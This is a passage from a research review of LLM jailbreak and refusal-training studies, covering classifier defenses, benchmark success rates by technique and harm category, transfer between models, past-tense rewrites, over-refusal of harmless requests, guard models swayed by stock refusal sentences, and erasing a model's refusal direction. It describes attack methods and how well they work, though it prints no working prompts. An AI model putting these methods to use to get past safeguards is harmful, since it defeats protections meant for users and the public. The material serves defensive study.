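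The answer classifier could also miss answers in code words that only the prompt explained, which counts against judging the answer by itself. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with an "exchange" classifier that reads both. They then reduced the compute it needed, first by having a small classifier screen all traffic and send about a tenth of it to a larger one, and in the latest version by using a probe on the model's own activations for the first screening.

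The table compares the systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
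| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

If the system in the first row added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 version did, the latest one adds less than 1%. The evidence for greater security is weaker than the evidence for the savings because successful attacks were rare. If the first two systems were equally strong, the exchange classifier would still do this well or better about a quarter of the time by chance. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, which would happen by chance less than 5% of the time if they were only as strong as the first. But the protected models also differed, as did the questions and rewards in some rounds.

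### What an answer judge still needs

People who keep the distinction between technique and goal can reply that these systems depend on it. A classifier can't recognize a harmful answer until someone has defined which goals are harmful. The chemical-weapons constitution is such a definition, and adding training examples from its list of permitted topics improved robustness by more than 40%. OpenAI likewise gives its models a separate written policy for each category of harm. The user's purpose also still matters under its policy, since a model should refuse someone who says they want to blow up a building, even if they ask only for information that would otherwise be allowed.

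Prompts are also useful evidence. With only Claude's safety training, 14% of a sample of the attackers' prompts succeeded. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The answer classifier alone might have caught many of the same attacks, but a developer who ignored the prompt would lose a check that can stop an attack before the model writes anything. Sharma and colleagues' prompt classifier also detects one technique regardless of the goal, since it flags any attempt to teach the model a cipher.

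The strongest reply comes from how the researchers made their data. They applied a list of styles to a list of questions, which works only if the style can change while the question stays the same. They knew this would sometimes fail, so when they built their test set, they compared the answer to each disguised prompt with the answer to the plain question and discarded the prompt if the two had too little in common.

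## Does a technique work equally well on every goal and every model?

A developer who has tested role-play on fifty harmful requests may want to predict how well it will work on another. Separate lists of techniques and goals help only if a technique has roughly the same effect on every goal, which in the log-odds model means that the interactions γ(t, g) are small. Several groups have tested many techniques against many goals, but most publish only averages, which are not enough to recover γ.

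### Seventeen attacks on sixteen kinds of question

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed published results. It tested 17 attacks on nine models from 2024 or earlier, using 160 questions, ten for each of 16 categories of prohibited use. It also tested every question without an attack. A language model graded the answers. In an earlier version of the study, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), a similar grader agreed with human labels on 95% of 640 responses.

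Average success rates for the attacks ranged from 16% for Base64 to 87% for an attack that adds an ending found by automated search to a fixed template. Averages by category varied less, from 37% for terrorist content to 70% for political activities. These averages aren't strictly comparable, because some attacks ran on only five of the models, and one attack got 50 tries per question and counted as a success if any worked. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) examines how choices like these can change a benchmark's conclusions.

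Chu and colleagues report that attacks with high overall success generally do well in each category too, as we'd expect if interactions were small. They also found exceptions, especially on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The template attack got answers to all the political questions and none of the terrorism questions, while translation into Zulu succeeded 40% of the time on both. They suggest that Llama 3.1 has extra safeguards against particular English phrases. The template attack keeps those phrases because it leaves the original question in the prompt, but translation removes them.

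The main paper discusses the exceptions without fitting an interaction. It does give the success rate for every attack and category on Llama 3.1, which is enough for a rough estimate. The categories fall into two groups of eight. When asked plainly, Llama 3.1 answered at most 10% of the questions in each category of the first group, which includes malware and physical harm. It answered at least 40% in each category of the second, which includes political activities and adult content. Averaging the published rates within each group gives:

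| Technique | Mostly refused categories | Other categories | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 4% | 74% | 72 |
| Template with searched ending | 24% | 86% | 20 |
| Searched ending alone | 31% | 65% | 4.2 |
| PAIR | 26% | 57% | 3.7 |
| Fragments and synonyms | 24% | 39% | 2.0 |
| Translation into Zulu | 19% | 24% | 1.4 |

With no interaction, the last column would have the same number in every row. The gap between 20 and 1.4 is much too large to be due to chance with 80 questions in each group. The template attack and the fragments attack did equally well on the categories that were mostly refused, so a developer who tested only those would badly underestimate the template attack on the rest.

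This weakens the case for separate lists less than it seems to, because Llama 3.1 answered most of the second group without a jailbreak. It still answers most of those questions when an attack leaves them readable, but it may misunderstand a translated question and fail to answer it. Developers care mainly about requests the model would otherwise refuse, and on these the five attacks' averages are much closer, from 19% to 31%.

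Even there, some interactions are hard to dismiss. The template attack succeeded on every question about bypassing safety filters and on none about malware. The searched ending alone did better on malware, with 60% against 33%. Each category had only ten questions, but chance is unlikely to explain the template attack's drop from every question to none.

Three handwritten persona prompts got no answers from Llama 3.1 in any category, including two where it answered every plain question. Llama 3.1 had apparently learned to refuse these prompts whatever they asked for, as Claude v1.3 did with role-plays in 2023.

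### The same comparison on newer models

The largest recent comparison comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, to eight open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. They report results for the plain requests and for 11 attacks.

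Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request in a structured format 32.8%. Encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text all had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. The hazards differed much less under attack than when asked about plainly:

| Hazard | Plain | Under attack | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
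| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% | 12.6 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% | 5.7 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.2% | 14.8% | 3.2 |
| Hate | 17.7% | 21.8% | 1.3 |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% | 0.8 |

The odds of an unsafe answer also changed by very different factors, which matters because gains in percentage points can differ without any interaction. The factor for violent crimes is uncertain because the plain rate comes from three unsafe answers out of 192. It could be as low as 4 or as high as 60, but it is very unlikely to be as low as the factor for sexual content. Maple and colleagues suggest that the factors differ because the hazards that models refuse most often have the most refusal behavior for an attack to get around.

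Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern in *JailbreakRadar*. Its goal mattered most in requests that used no technique. Goals that are hard to achieve with a plain request are therefore less protected under attack than a statistical model with no interaction between goal and technique would predict.

Grading errors may explain part of the convergence. When Maple and colleagues checked their automatic judge against human labels, it flagged 37.9% of the safe responses as unsafe. Its false-positive rate must have been lower on the benchmark itself, because some hazards scored below that. The judge presumably makes few mistakes on flat refusals and many on answers in unusual formats. Attacks produce more of those answers, so false positives could be raising the rates for every hazard and making them look alike.

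Maple and colleagues describe hazards and attacks as "orthogonal" in the design of their benchmark, because one attack can target every hazard and every hazard can be tested with several attacks. They report results only as averages for each attack family and each hazard. The consortium withholds the record of which attack was used with which request, partly so that developers can't tune their models to the benchmark. Readers therefore can't tell whether role-play works as well for weapons as for defamation.

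### Universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak, which works on every goal, is the limiting case of a technique independent of its goal. In the log-odds model, its technique effect α(t) is so large that the goal hardly affects the success rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technique's odds of success are 1,000 to 1 on a typical goal, and that an interaction cuts them to 100 to 1 on another goal. The success rate drops only from 99.9% to 99.0%, so the technique looks independent of the goal even though the interaction is large.

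So a universal jailbreak doesn't prove that interactions are small. The template attack in *JailbreakRadar* got answers to nearly every question from Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and would have seemed universal if tested only on those three models. On Llama 3.1, its success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the category. A technique can also be independent of the goal without being universal, like the persona prompts that failed on everything.

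Developers use the term "universal jailbreak" more narrowly. Sharma and colleagues wanted a jailbreak that worked on all ten of their weapons questions, and Cunningham and colleagues require success on most of the questions in one domain. Both sets of goals are closely related, so a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons might fail for harassment or fraud. This definition is sensible for a developer worried about weapons, because someone trying to make a weapon needs answers to many related questions. But it measures how well a technique carries over within a domain, and the case for separate lists also depends on how well it carries over between domains.

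### How much the model matters

The effect of a technique depends heavily on the model. In *JailbreakRadar*, one handwritten persona prompt succeeded on every question with DeepSeek-V3 and on none with Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. Translation into Zulu succeeded 79% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 1% on Google's PaLM 2. *JailbreakRadar* attributes this gap partly to ability, since a model that can't read Zulu can't answer in it. PAIR, which rewrites its prompts for each target model, varied less, with success rates from 41% to 92%.

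*aiXamine* measured the gap between each model's best and worst category on each test, using 121 models. The average gap was 47.0 percentage points for jailbreak robustness, compared with 16.8 for safety alignment and 13.6 for unfamiliar styles of text. The paper concludes that resisting one style of jailbreak gives almost no guarantee of resisting another.

The categories in the jailbreak tests are styles of attack, so the 47 points measure how much results vary with technique. They don't measure whether a technique works better on malware than on fraud. The gap alone also doesn't show that a technique's effectiveness depends on the model, because it would also be large if some techniques were stronger than others against every model. The comparison with 13.6 is weak too, because that test measures whether models can still judge a text's sentiment after it is rewritten in, for example, Shakespearean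 English. Safety alignment is a closer comparison because most of its categories are kinds of harm, but most leading models score above 90% on it, which leaves little room for a gap.

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to fitting the interaction required for the argument. The researchers gave 363 prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni, in English and Mexican Spanish, with and without images. Native speakers rated the answers, and the researchers fitted a log-odds model that let the effect of each technique vary with the language. In English, the odds of success were 3.2 times as high for role-play as for adding noise or distractions to the prompt. In Spanish, they were 1.5 times as high, a difference that could have been due to chance. Pixtral was more vulnerable than Qwen in English (50.5% against 31.2%) but slightly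 less vulnerable in Spanish (32.0% against 35.6%).

Ford and colleagues also included harm category in the model and let its effect vary with language, but they describe no interaction term for technique and harm category. Such a term would be hard to interpret with their data anyway, because the prompt writers chose a single technique for each request. If a role-play about fraud succeeds, the reason could be role-play, fraud, the combination, or the wording of that one prompt. A prompt one standard deviation above average had 5.7 times the odds of success of an average prompt, which is more than role-play's advantage over noise in English. An interaction between technique and goal could account for part of that variation between prompts, but researchers would have to try several techniques on the same request to isolate it.

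### Why jailbreaks transfer between models

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied when a technique's result on one model applies to another, using 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They applied 33 techniques to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model.

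They found two factors that predict transfer. The first is the strength of the jailbreak on the original model, meaning the average score of its ten answers for harmfulness and usefulness. The second is how similarly the two models represent ordinary prompts. To measure similarity, they took 10,000 harmless instructions and found the 100 nearest neighbors of each one in each model's activation space. If G is the set of neighbor pairs in one model and G′ the set in the other, the similarity is

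m = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

If the two models share 50 neighbors for each instruction, then m = 50/150, or about 0.33. Among the 380 ordered pairs of models, strength on one model always predicted success on the other well when the two were very similar. It predicted success well for some dissimilar pairs and poorly for others.

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions while keeping its own refusals of harmful ones. They did this for three pairs of models from different families. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbors per instruction to about 59. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator worked better on the imitated model after the training than before. The imitated model hadn't changed, so the training must have changed which jailbreaks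 were strong on the imitator. This is good evidence that making models more alike increases transfer, but weaker evidence that shared representations are the cause, because imitation also changes a model's style and habits.

The version published at ICLR in 2026, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that persona-style jailbreaks transfer far more often than ciphers. Its explanation is that natural-language attacks exploit something models have in common, while ciphers depend on the quirks of a particular model. A developer could therefore reasonably expect a new persona attack on a competitor's model to threaten its own, but would have less reason to expect this of a cipher. The developer would still have to test the persona attack, because some models resist particular personas completely, as Llama 3.1 did.

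Some of the apparent transfer could also come from the goal. The analysis pools all 10,329 prompts, and some of the 313 requests are probably easier than others to get answered on every model. If two models both answer the mild requests and refuse the severe ones, a prompt's strength on one will predict its success on the other, even if the models are vulnerable to entirely different techniques. Comparing techniques within each request would remove this problem. The goal is less likely to explain the result of the imitation experiment, though an imitator might also come to answer the same borderline requests as the model it copies.

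### An estimate that existing data could support

To determine how much a technique's success depends on the goal, researchers would need to publish results for every combination of technique and goal, then fit the interaction on the log-odds scale. The goals should be ones the model refuses when asked plainly, or the estimate will mostly reflect questions that never needed a jailbreak. The grader must also be about equally accurate for every technique. A grader that misreads translated answers, for instance, would create a false interaction.

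Sample size is the other requirement. The simplest interaction compares two techniques on two goals, using four cells of the table. If the success rate is about 30% in each cell and each cell has n separate questions, the standard error of the interaction is roughly

2 / √(0.21 n)

With ten questions per cell, as in *JailbreakRadar*, the interaction's standard error is about 1.4 in log-odds. An interaction has to be about twice its standard error to stand out from chance, so it would have to change the odds about 16-fold. Detecting a twofold change takes about 160 questions per cell. Repeating the same ten questions doesn't solve the problem, because the result would still depend on which ten were chosen.

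Asking 160 questions in each cell, meaning each pairing of 17 attacks with 16 categories, would take about 43,500 attempts per model. Angell and colleagues have already collected more than twice that many answers from each of 20 models, applying every technique to every request. Grouping their 313 requests into six kinds of harm would give about 50 requests per cell, enough to detect interactions that change the odds three- or fourfold.

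## Does refusal training respond to harm or to wording?

A model that learns in refusal training to refuse "Give me a guide to cheating in online exams" may have learned that helping people cheat is harmful, or only that requests containing the word "cheating" should be refused. It would behave the same on the training data either way. But a model that had learned only the vocabulary and grammar of the harmful training requests would answer a harmful request worded differently and refuse a harmless one worded like them.

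*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) attributes both needless refusals and missed harms to a single cause. It gives every request two labels, s for whether the surrounding words look risky and o for whether an answer would have harmful consequences. It then assumes that current training makes models rely on s and neglect o. The evidence for this is much stronger for needless refusals than for missed harms.

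### Harmful requests in the past tense

The best-known evidence on missed harms comes from *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024). They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. For instance, a request for a cheating guide would become a question about how people used to cheat. They tried up to 20 versions of each question and counted the request as answered if GPT-4 judged any of the replies harmful.

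GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests, with one try each, and 88% of the past-tense ones, with 20 tries each. The extra tries make the comparison unfair, but a single past-tense version already worked 57% of the time. With 20 tries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 53% of the past-tense requests and Llama 3 8B answered 27%. Neither model answered any direct request.

If each try had an independent 57% chance of success, practically every request would be answered within 20 tries. GPT-4o refused 12% of the requests on all 20 tries, so some requests were much more resistant than others. On most models, the rewrites worked almost every time for hacking and fraud, and less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the last three categories contain more words that mark them as harmful.

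The effect is real, but the 88% figure is probably too high. When Llama 3 70B judged the same GPT-4o answers, the rate was 65%. Putting a request in the past tense can also change its meaning, so some of the answers may have been reasonable replies to the changed question. Against OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, the attack's success rates were 84% and 78%, but the answers were often less specific and less useful to an attacker.

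Questions about the future worked less often than questions about the past, succeeding on 61% of requests for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the models are not equally vulnerable to every change of tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal training may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about history as more benign.

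These models are now old, but *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a weakness to past-tense phrasing in every model it tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried to fix the problem in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained it to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, mixed with different amounts of ordinary conversation, and tested it on the other 50 requests:

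| Refusals in the training mix | Past-tense harmful requests answered | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The fix was easy and carried over to requests outside the training data, so GPT-3.5 Turbo had learned more than which specific questions to refuse. But the model also began to refuse harmless requests on similar topics. Neither the training data nor the test included harmless questions about the past to match the harmful ones, so we can't tell from the table how often the model would refuse an ordinary question about history.

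### Harmless requests in alarming words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that sound unsafe because they use alarming words, 25 of each of ten types. The types include figures of speech, such as killing time at an airport, and questions about violence in video games. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on these, so the researchers also wrote 200 unsafe questions by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, they changed "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

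With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 70B refused 38% of the safe questions outright and partly refused another 22%. Without that prompt, which Meta later withdrew, it refused 14% outright. GPT-4 refused 6% of the safe questions outright and all but one of the unsafe ones.

Röttger and colleagues call the problem "lexical overfitting", meaning that a model is too sensitive to particular words. That fits most of their examples, but Llama 2 often refused even when it had evidently recognized that a question was about a game. In one answer, it refused to advise on killing anyone "whether in a video game or in real life". The question's wording still influenced the refusal more than it should have.

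### What remains when the harm is gone

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the source of such refusals in the training data. In one harmful training request, a user asks for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Most of the request's content is innocent, since people often ask for help with videos and product endorsements. A model trained to refuse this request may learn to associate the innocent parts with refusal too.

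To test this, they had GPT-4o take each harmful training request and remove only the harm. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They call these leftovers "refusal triggers", and checked that GPT-4o itself would answer each one. They then trained models with a loss of the form

L = α · L_harmful + (1 − α) · L_harmless

L_harmful is low when the model refuses harmful requests, L_harmless is low when it answers harmless ones, and α sets the balance between them.

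The main test used a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals already removed. This model refused 3.6% of the triggers before training, 100% after training on harmful requests alone (α = 1), and 71% after training with harmless data mixed in (α = 0.2).

The 100% figure is weak evidence about wording. A model that sees only refusals in training can learn to refuse everything, and this one also refused 96% of versions that GPT-4o had reworded until they barely resembled the original. The 71% figure is more informative because it fell to 45% for those heavily reworded versions, so refusal depended on similarity to the harmful requests. Even with harmless data, though, some refusals were indiscriminate. One Llama 3 model trained with ordinary instructions refused 96% of grade-school math problems.

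Xue and colleagues' remedy is to use the triggers themselves as harmless training data. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 generic instructions from a public dataset called Alpaca. The table averages their results over five sets of harmless prompts and three sets of harmful ones:

| Model and training method | Harmless refused, generic data | Harmless refused, matched data | Harmful answered, generic data | Harmful answered, matched data |
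|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, supervised | 90% | 29% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5, supervised | 67% | 28% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | 35% | 16% | 2.8% | 13.3% |

The gain on harmless prompts is large, and the loss on harmful prompts is small under supervised training, where the model imitates example answers. Under reinforcement learning, however, the model failed to refuse about one harmful request in eight. These requests used no jailbreak technique. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miscount partial or unusually worded refusals.

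The best evidence that wording matters is a further test in which Xue and colleagues replaced the matched examples with reworded ones less similar to the harmful requests. The model then refused 55% of one set of harmless prompts, up from 21%, and 60% with the least similar examples. It answered about 4% of harmful requests, down from 8%. If training on more harmless requests were enough, the choice of requests should have made little difference.

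### Crossing harm with alarming words

None of these studies varies harm and vocabulary separately. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, does this with a two-by-two test, having fixed the list of alarming words and the harm labels before looking at any results. Each cell has 120 prompts. The refusal rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, were:

| | With alarming words | Without alarming words |
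|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 100% | 100% |
| **Harmless** | 59% | 8% |

Alarming words made a big difference to the refusal rate for harmless requests and none to the rate for harmful ones. But a model that already refuses every request in a cell can't refuse more, so the top row could hide an effect. To check, Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that refuses less often. SmolLM2 refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming words, 59% of harmful requests without them, and 12% of harmless requests with them.

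The comparison between 59% and 12% is the most useful because it sets harm against vocabulary. SmolLM2 refused harmful requests without alarming words about five times as often as harmless requests with them. If it had mainly responded to alarming words, it would have refused the harmless requests more often. The gap between 66% and 59% is too small to interpret, since with 120 prompts per cell the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −5 to 19 percentage points.

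The prompts limit how much this proves. The harmful prompts all come from AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions, while the harmless prompts with alarming words come from XSTest and the other harmless ones from Alpaca. AdvBench prompts are mostly instructions to write or make something, and XSTest prompts are all questions, so a model could partly separate the two by sentence form without recognizing harm. Kwon also compared different AdvBench requests, some with alarming words and some without, instead of adding or removing those words in the same requests. The purpose of the harmful requests without listed words may still be clear in other ways.

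This is also a single-author study of two tiny models, and the evidence from larger models points the other way. Golchin and Wetter (2026) report in *Intent Laundering* that models including Gemini 3 Pro stopped refusing most harmful requests once the openly alarming language was removed. However, their revisions also changed the context, so vocabulary may not be the cause.

### Training on all four cells

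A developer can try to break the link between wording and refusal by training on balanced data. One such set, WildJailbreak from *WildTeaming at Scale*, contains plain harmful, plain harmless, disguised harmful and disguised harmless prompts. The plain harmless part, inspired by XSTest, has about 50,000 requests that resemble unsafe ones or discuss sensitive topics innocently, and the disguised harmless part has nearly 79,000 prompts.

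The researchers left out different cells to see what each contributed. All the models in this table are 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, trained on the same 300,000 ordinary instructions plus the safety data listed:

| Safety data added | Plain harmful answered | Disguised harmful answered | XSTest safe questions refused | Disguised harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
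| Plain harmful | 5.0% | 58.2% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Plain harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Disguised harmful | 32.1% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 54.8% |
| Disguised harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| All four | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |

Training on plain harmful requests barely increased refusals on XSTest, from 8.4% to 10.4%. Xue and colleagues saw wholesale refusal instead. The increase may have been small here because the 300,000 ordinary instructions already include plenty of harmless sentences with words like "kill". They probably include very few harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, which are the kind the model overreacted to.

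The table also has evidence that these models didn't learn a general idea of harm. A model trained to refuse plain harmful requests still answered 58% of the disguised ones. More surprisingly, a model trained on both kinds of disguised request answered 21% of the plain harmful ones. If it had learned to refuse harm whatever the wording, removing the disguise should have made refusal easier.

### Guard models that trust a refusal

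Guard models can learn the reverse association, treating words of refusal as a sign of safety. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined two datasets for training guards that judge responses. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A response can contain both a refusal and harmful instructions, but training on this data does almost nothing to teach a guard that.

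In a test of nine guards, a stock refusal sentence was added to harmful responses and everything else was left unchanged. WildGuard, trained on WildGuardMix, changed its verdict to safe for 38% of 282 harmful responses with at least one of three such sentences. With neutral sentences, the figure was 0.7%. The two GuardReasoner models, trained on GR-Train, changed 22% and 16% of their verdicts.

Two guards trained on a different dataset, Aegis2, changed only about 5%, barely more than they did with neutral sentences. Aegis2 includes 5,200 extra safe responses that redirect the user, explain a danger or offer other help, so safety and refusal are less closely tied in its data. Smaller guards were generally worse than larger ones from the same family, by an average of six or seven percentage points.

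A complete refusal sentence changed WildGuard's verdict more often than fragments of it did, and a fragment that contained no refusal never changed it, so the effect doesn't come from single words. WildGuard had learned to treat the meaning "I refuse" as evidence that the rest of the response was safe. Feng and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining by suppressing a few of each guard's internal components. Across seven guards, the average share of changed verdicts fell from 16% to 3%, and the guards recognized genuine refusals about as well as before.

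Models trained to resist prompt injection can also learn shortcuts. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that this training can make a model increasingly ignore the later parts of a prompt, even when the whole prompt is harmless.

### How far the evidence conflicts

XSTest, Xue and colleagues, and Kwon all find that models refuse harmless requests more often when the requests resemble harmful ones.

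In Kwon's test, models refused harmful requests at about the same rate with or without alarming words, whereas putting such requests in the past tense got GPT-4o to answer more than half of them. Both results can be true, because a question about the past can keep every alarming word in the original while appearing to ask for an account of events instead of instructions. The past-tense result is therefore evidence that refusal depends on the form of a request, and Kwon's result is evidence that it doesn't depend much on particular alarming words.

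Newer models also seem sensitive to form. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu et al., 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4, on 115 tasks, each written in three versions with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose. The models were most likely to stay safe on all three versions when the task was to produce a plan or procedure. They did worse on explanations and troubleshooting, where the harmful details are less obviously instructions. Phrasing a request as a past-tense question also moves it from a procedure toward an explanation.

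Uppaal and colleagues also wrote four paraphrases of each ambiguous request. On average, a model's answers were safe for all five wordings in 53% of cases, unsafe for all five in 21%, and mixed in 25%. Small changes of wording can evidently change whether a model answers an ambiguous request safely, but some of the mixed results are probably noise. Many of the models choose their words partly at random, so they might have given both safe and unsafe answers to five copies of the same prompt. The automatic grader's harm ratings for ambiguous requests also differed from people's by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

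Vocabulary thus probably causes more false refusals than missed harms. A plausible reason is that alarming words appear in the training data mostly in requests the model should refuse, so the model learns to treat them as enough reason to refuse. The data also includes plainly harmful requests without such words, so the model doesn't learn to refuse only when they appear. Missed harms come more from forms of request that refusal training hardly covers, such as historical questions and elaborate disguises. Wei and colleagues described this failure as mismatched generalization.

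This is a fairly limited defense of refusal training. Removing alarming words leaves a plain request, the kind refusal training covers best, so it is a much easier test than changing the technique. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, distinguishes refusing particular wordings from avoiding a harm however someone phrases the request. A benchmark of plain requests is evidence that a model avoids the harm only if the results also hold for reworded versions and unfamiliar attacks.

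### An experiment that would decide

A better test would write every request in eight versions: harmful or harmless, with or without alarming words, and with or without a technique such as a change of tense. The harmless version should differ from the harmful one as little as possible, as in XSTest. If p is the probability of a refusal, the results would fit a model like this:

log[p / (1 − p)] = μ + aH + bW + cT + dHW + eHT

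H is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, W is 1 if the request has alarming words, and T is 1 if it uses the technique. Alarming words have an effect of b on harmless requests and b + d on harmful ones. The technique has an effect of c + e on harmful requests.

If refusal responds only to harm, a will be large and the other terms close to zero. If it responds mainly to vocabulary, b and b + d will both be large. The account above predicts a large b, a small b + d, and a strongly negative c + e. Kwon's figures imply a b of about 2.8 for Qwen and a b + d of about 0.3 for SmolLM2. These fit the predictions for b and b + d, but they come from different models, and the Qwen figure compares prompts from different datasets.

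The model under test should refuse some but not all of the requests in each cell. Researchers should repeat identical prompts to measure how often answers vary by chance, and have people check whether each answer serves the original request. They would also need more data than Kwon had. They would need about 750 independent requests per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one between 66% and 59%.

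Paraphrases only partly make up for a shortage of requests, because a model tends to treat different wordings of a request alike. Kaur gives the standard correction for this:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number of wordings per request, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same request. With ten wordings per request, matching 750 independent prompts takes 1,425 prompts if the correlation is 0.1 and 4,125 if it is 0.5. Using the same requests in every cell would lower these numbers, because each request would be compared with itself across cells.

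An experiment on finished models still can't establish what refusal training taught them. To test this, researchers could train two copies of the same base model, one on data where alarming words appear only in harmful requests and the other on data where they appear equally often in harmless ones. If vocabulary causes false refusals but not missed harms, the first copy should refuse many more harmless requests containing alarming words than the second, and both should refuse harmful requests without those words at about the same rate.

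## Do techniques hide the goal from the model or only suppress refusal?

A model may write the film scene that explains how to cheat in an online exam because the script format hides the harm, making its activations look like those for a harmless request. Or the activations may still show that the request is harmful, but something prevents a refusal.

If the model's activations still represent the harmful goal, a developer can detect it with a probe, whatever the technique. JBShield relies on this when it looks for a toxic concept in the activations from a disguised prompt. Otherwise, the defense has to recover the goal another way, such as decoding the prompt or reading the model's answer.

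### A single direction for refusal

To test whether the refusal direction r controls refusal, Arditi and colleagues erased it from each activation h with

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If h = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4), so the activation keeps everything except its component along r. With r erased, the models stopped refusing harmful requests. With r added, they refused harmless ones.

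The direction r could still represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two, because the models refused the harmful prompts used to calculate it and answered the harmless ones. It is also not the only refusal direction, though *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that steering a model along any of them has much the same effect.

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (2025), Yu, Do and colleagues treat r as a measure of how harmful a request looks to the model. They tested four attacks on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Successful attacks of all four kinds moved the activations away from r. When the researchers reset the component along r to its average for plain harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working.

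So these attacks depend on weakening r. Yu and colleagues conclude that the attacks make harmful requests look benign to the model, but the result would be the same if r were only a signal to refuse and the model still represented the harm elsewhere.

Their defense, ReFAT, trains a model to refuse harmful requests while r is erased from its activations part of the time. The model then has to base its refusals on something else. Because training changes the activations, ReFAT recalculates r every four steps. This table averages the reported attack success rates over the three models:

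| Attack | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 8% | 6% |
| Searched gibberish ending (GCG) | 51% | 47% | 14% |
| PAIR | 46% | 34% | 14% |
| AutoDAN | 31% | 21% | 12% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 35% | 11% | 7% |
| Erasing r directly | 77% | 55% | 17% |

ReFAT's advantage over ordinary refusal training was largest when r was erased directly. Among the four prompt-based attacks, the advantage was largest on GCG and smallest on handwritten jailbreaks. ReFAT increased one part of the training computation by about 50%, far less than methods that search for new attacks during training do. Models trained with ReFAT still answered between 88% and 98% of a sample of XSTest's safe questions.

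A model that can refuse with r erased must have some other information about the request, which could be a separate representation of harm. But Yu and colleagues erased r only for harmful requests, so the models may also have learned to treat its absence as a warning. ReFAT still failed on some GCG prompts that pushed the model into Italian or slang, probably because the researchers calculated r from instructions in standard English.

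### Harm and refusal at different tokens

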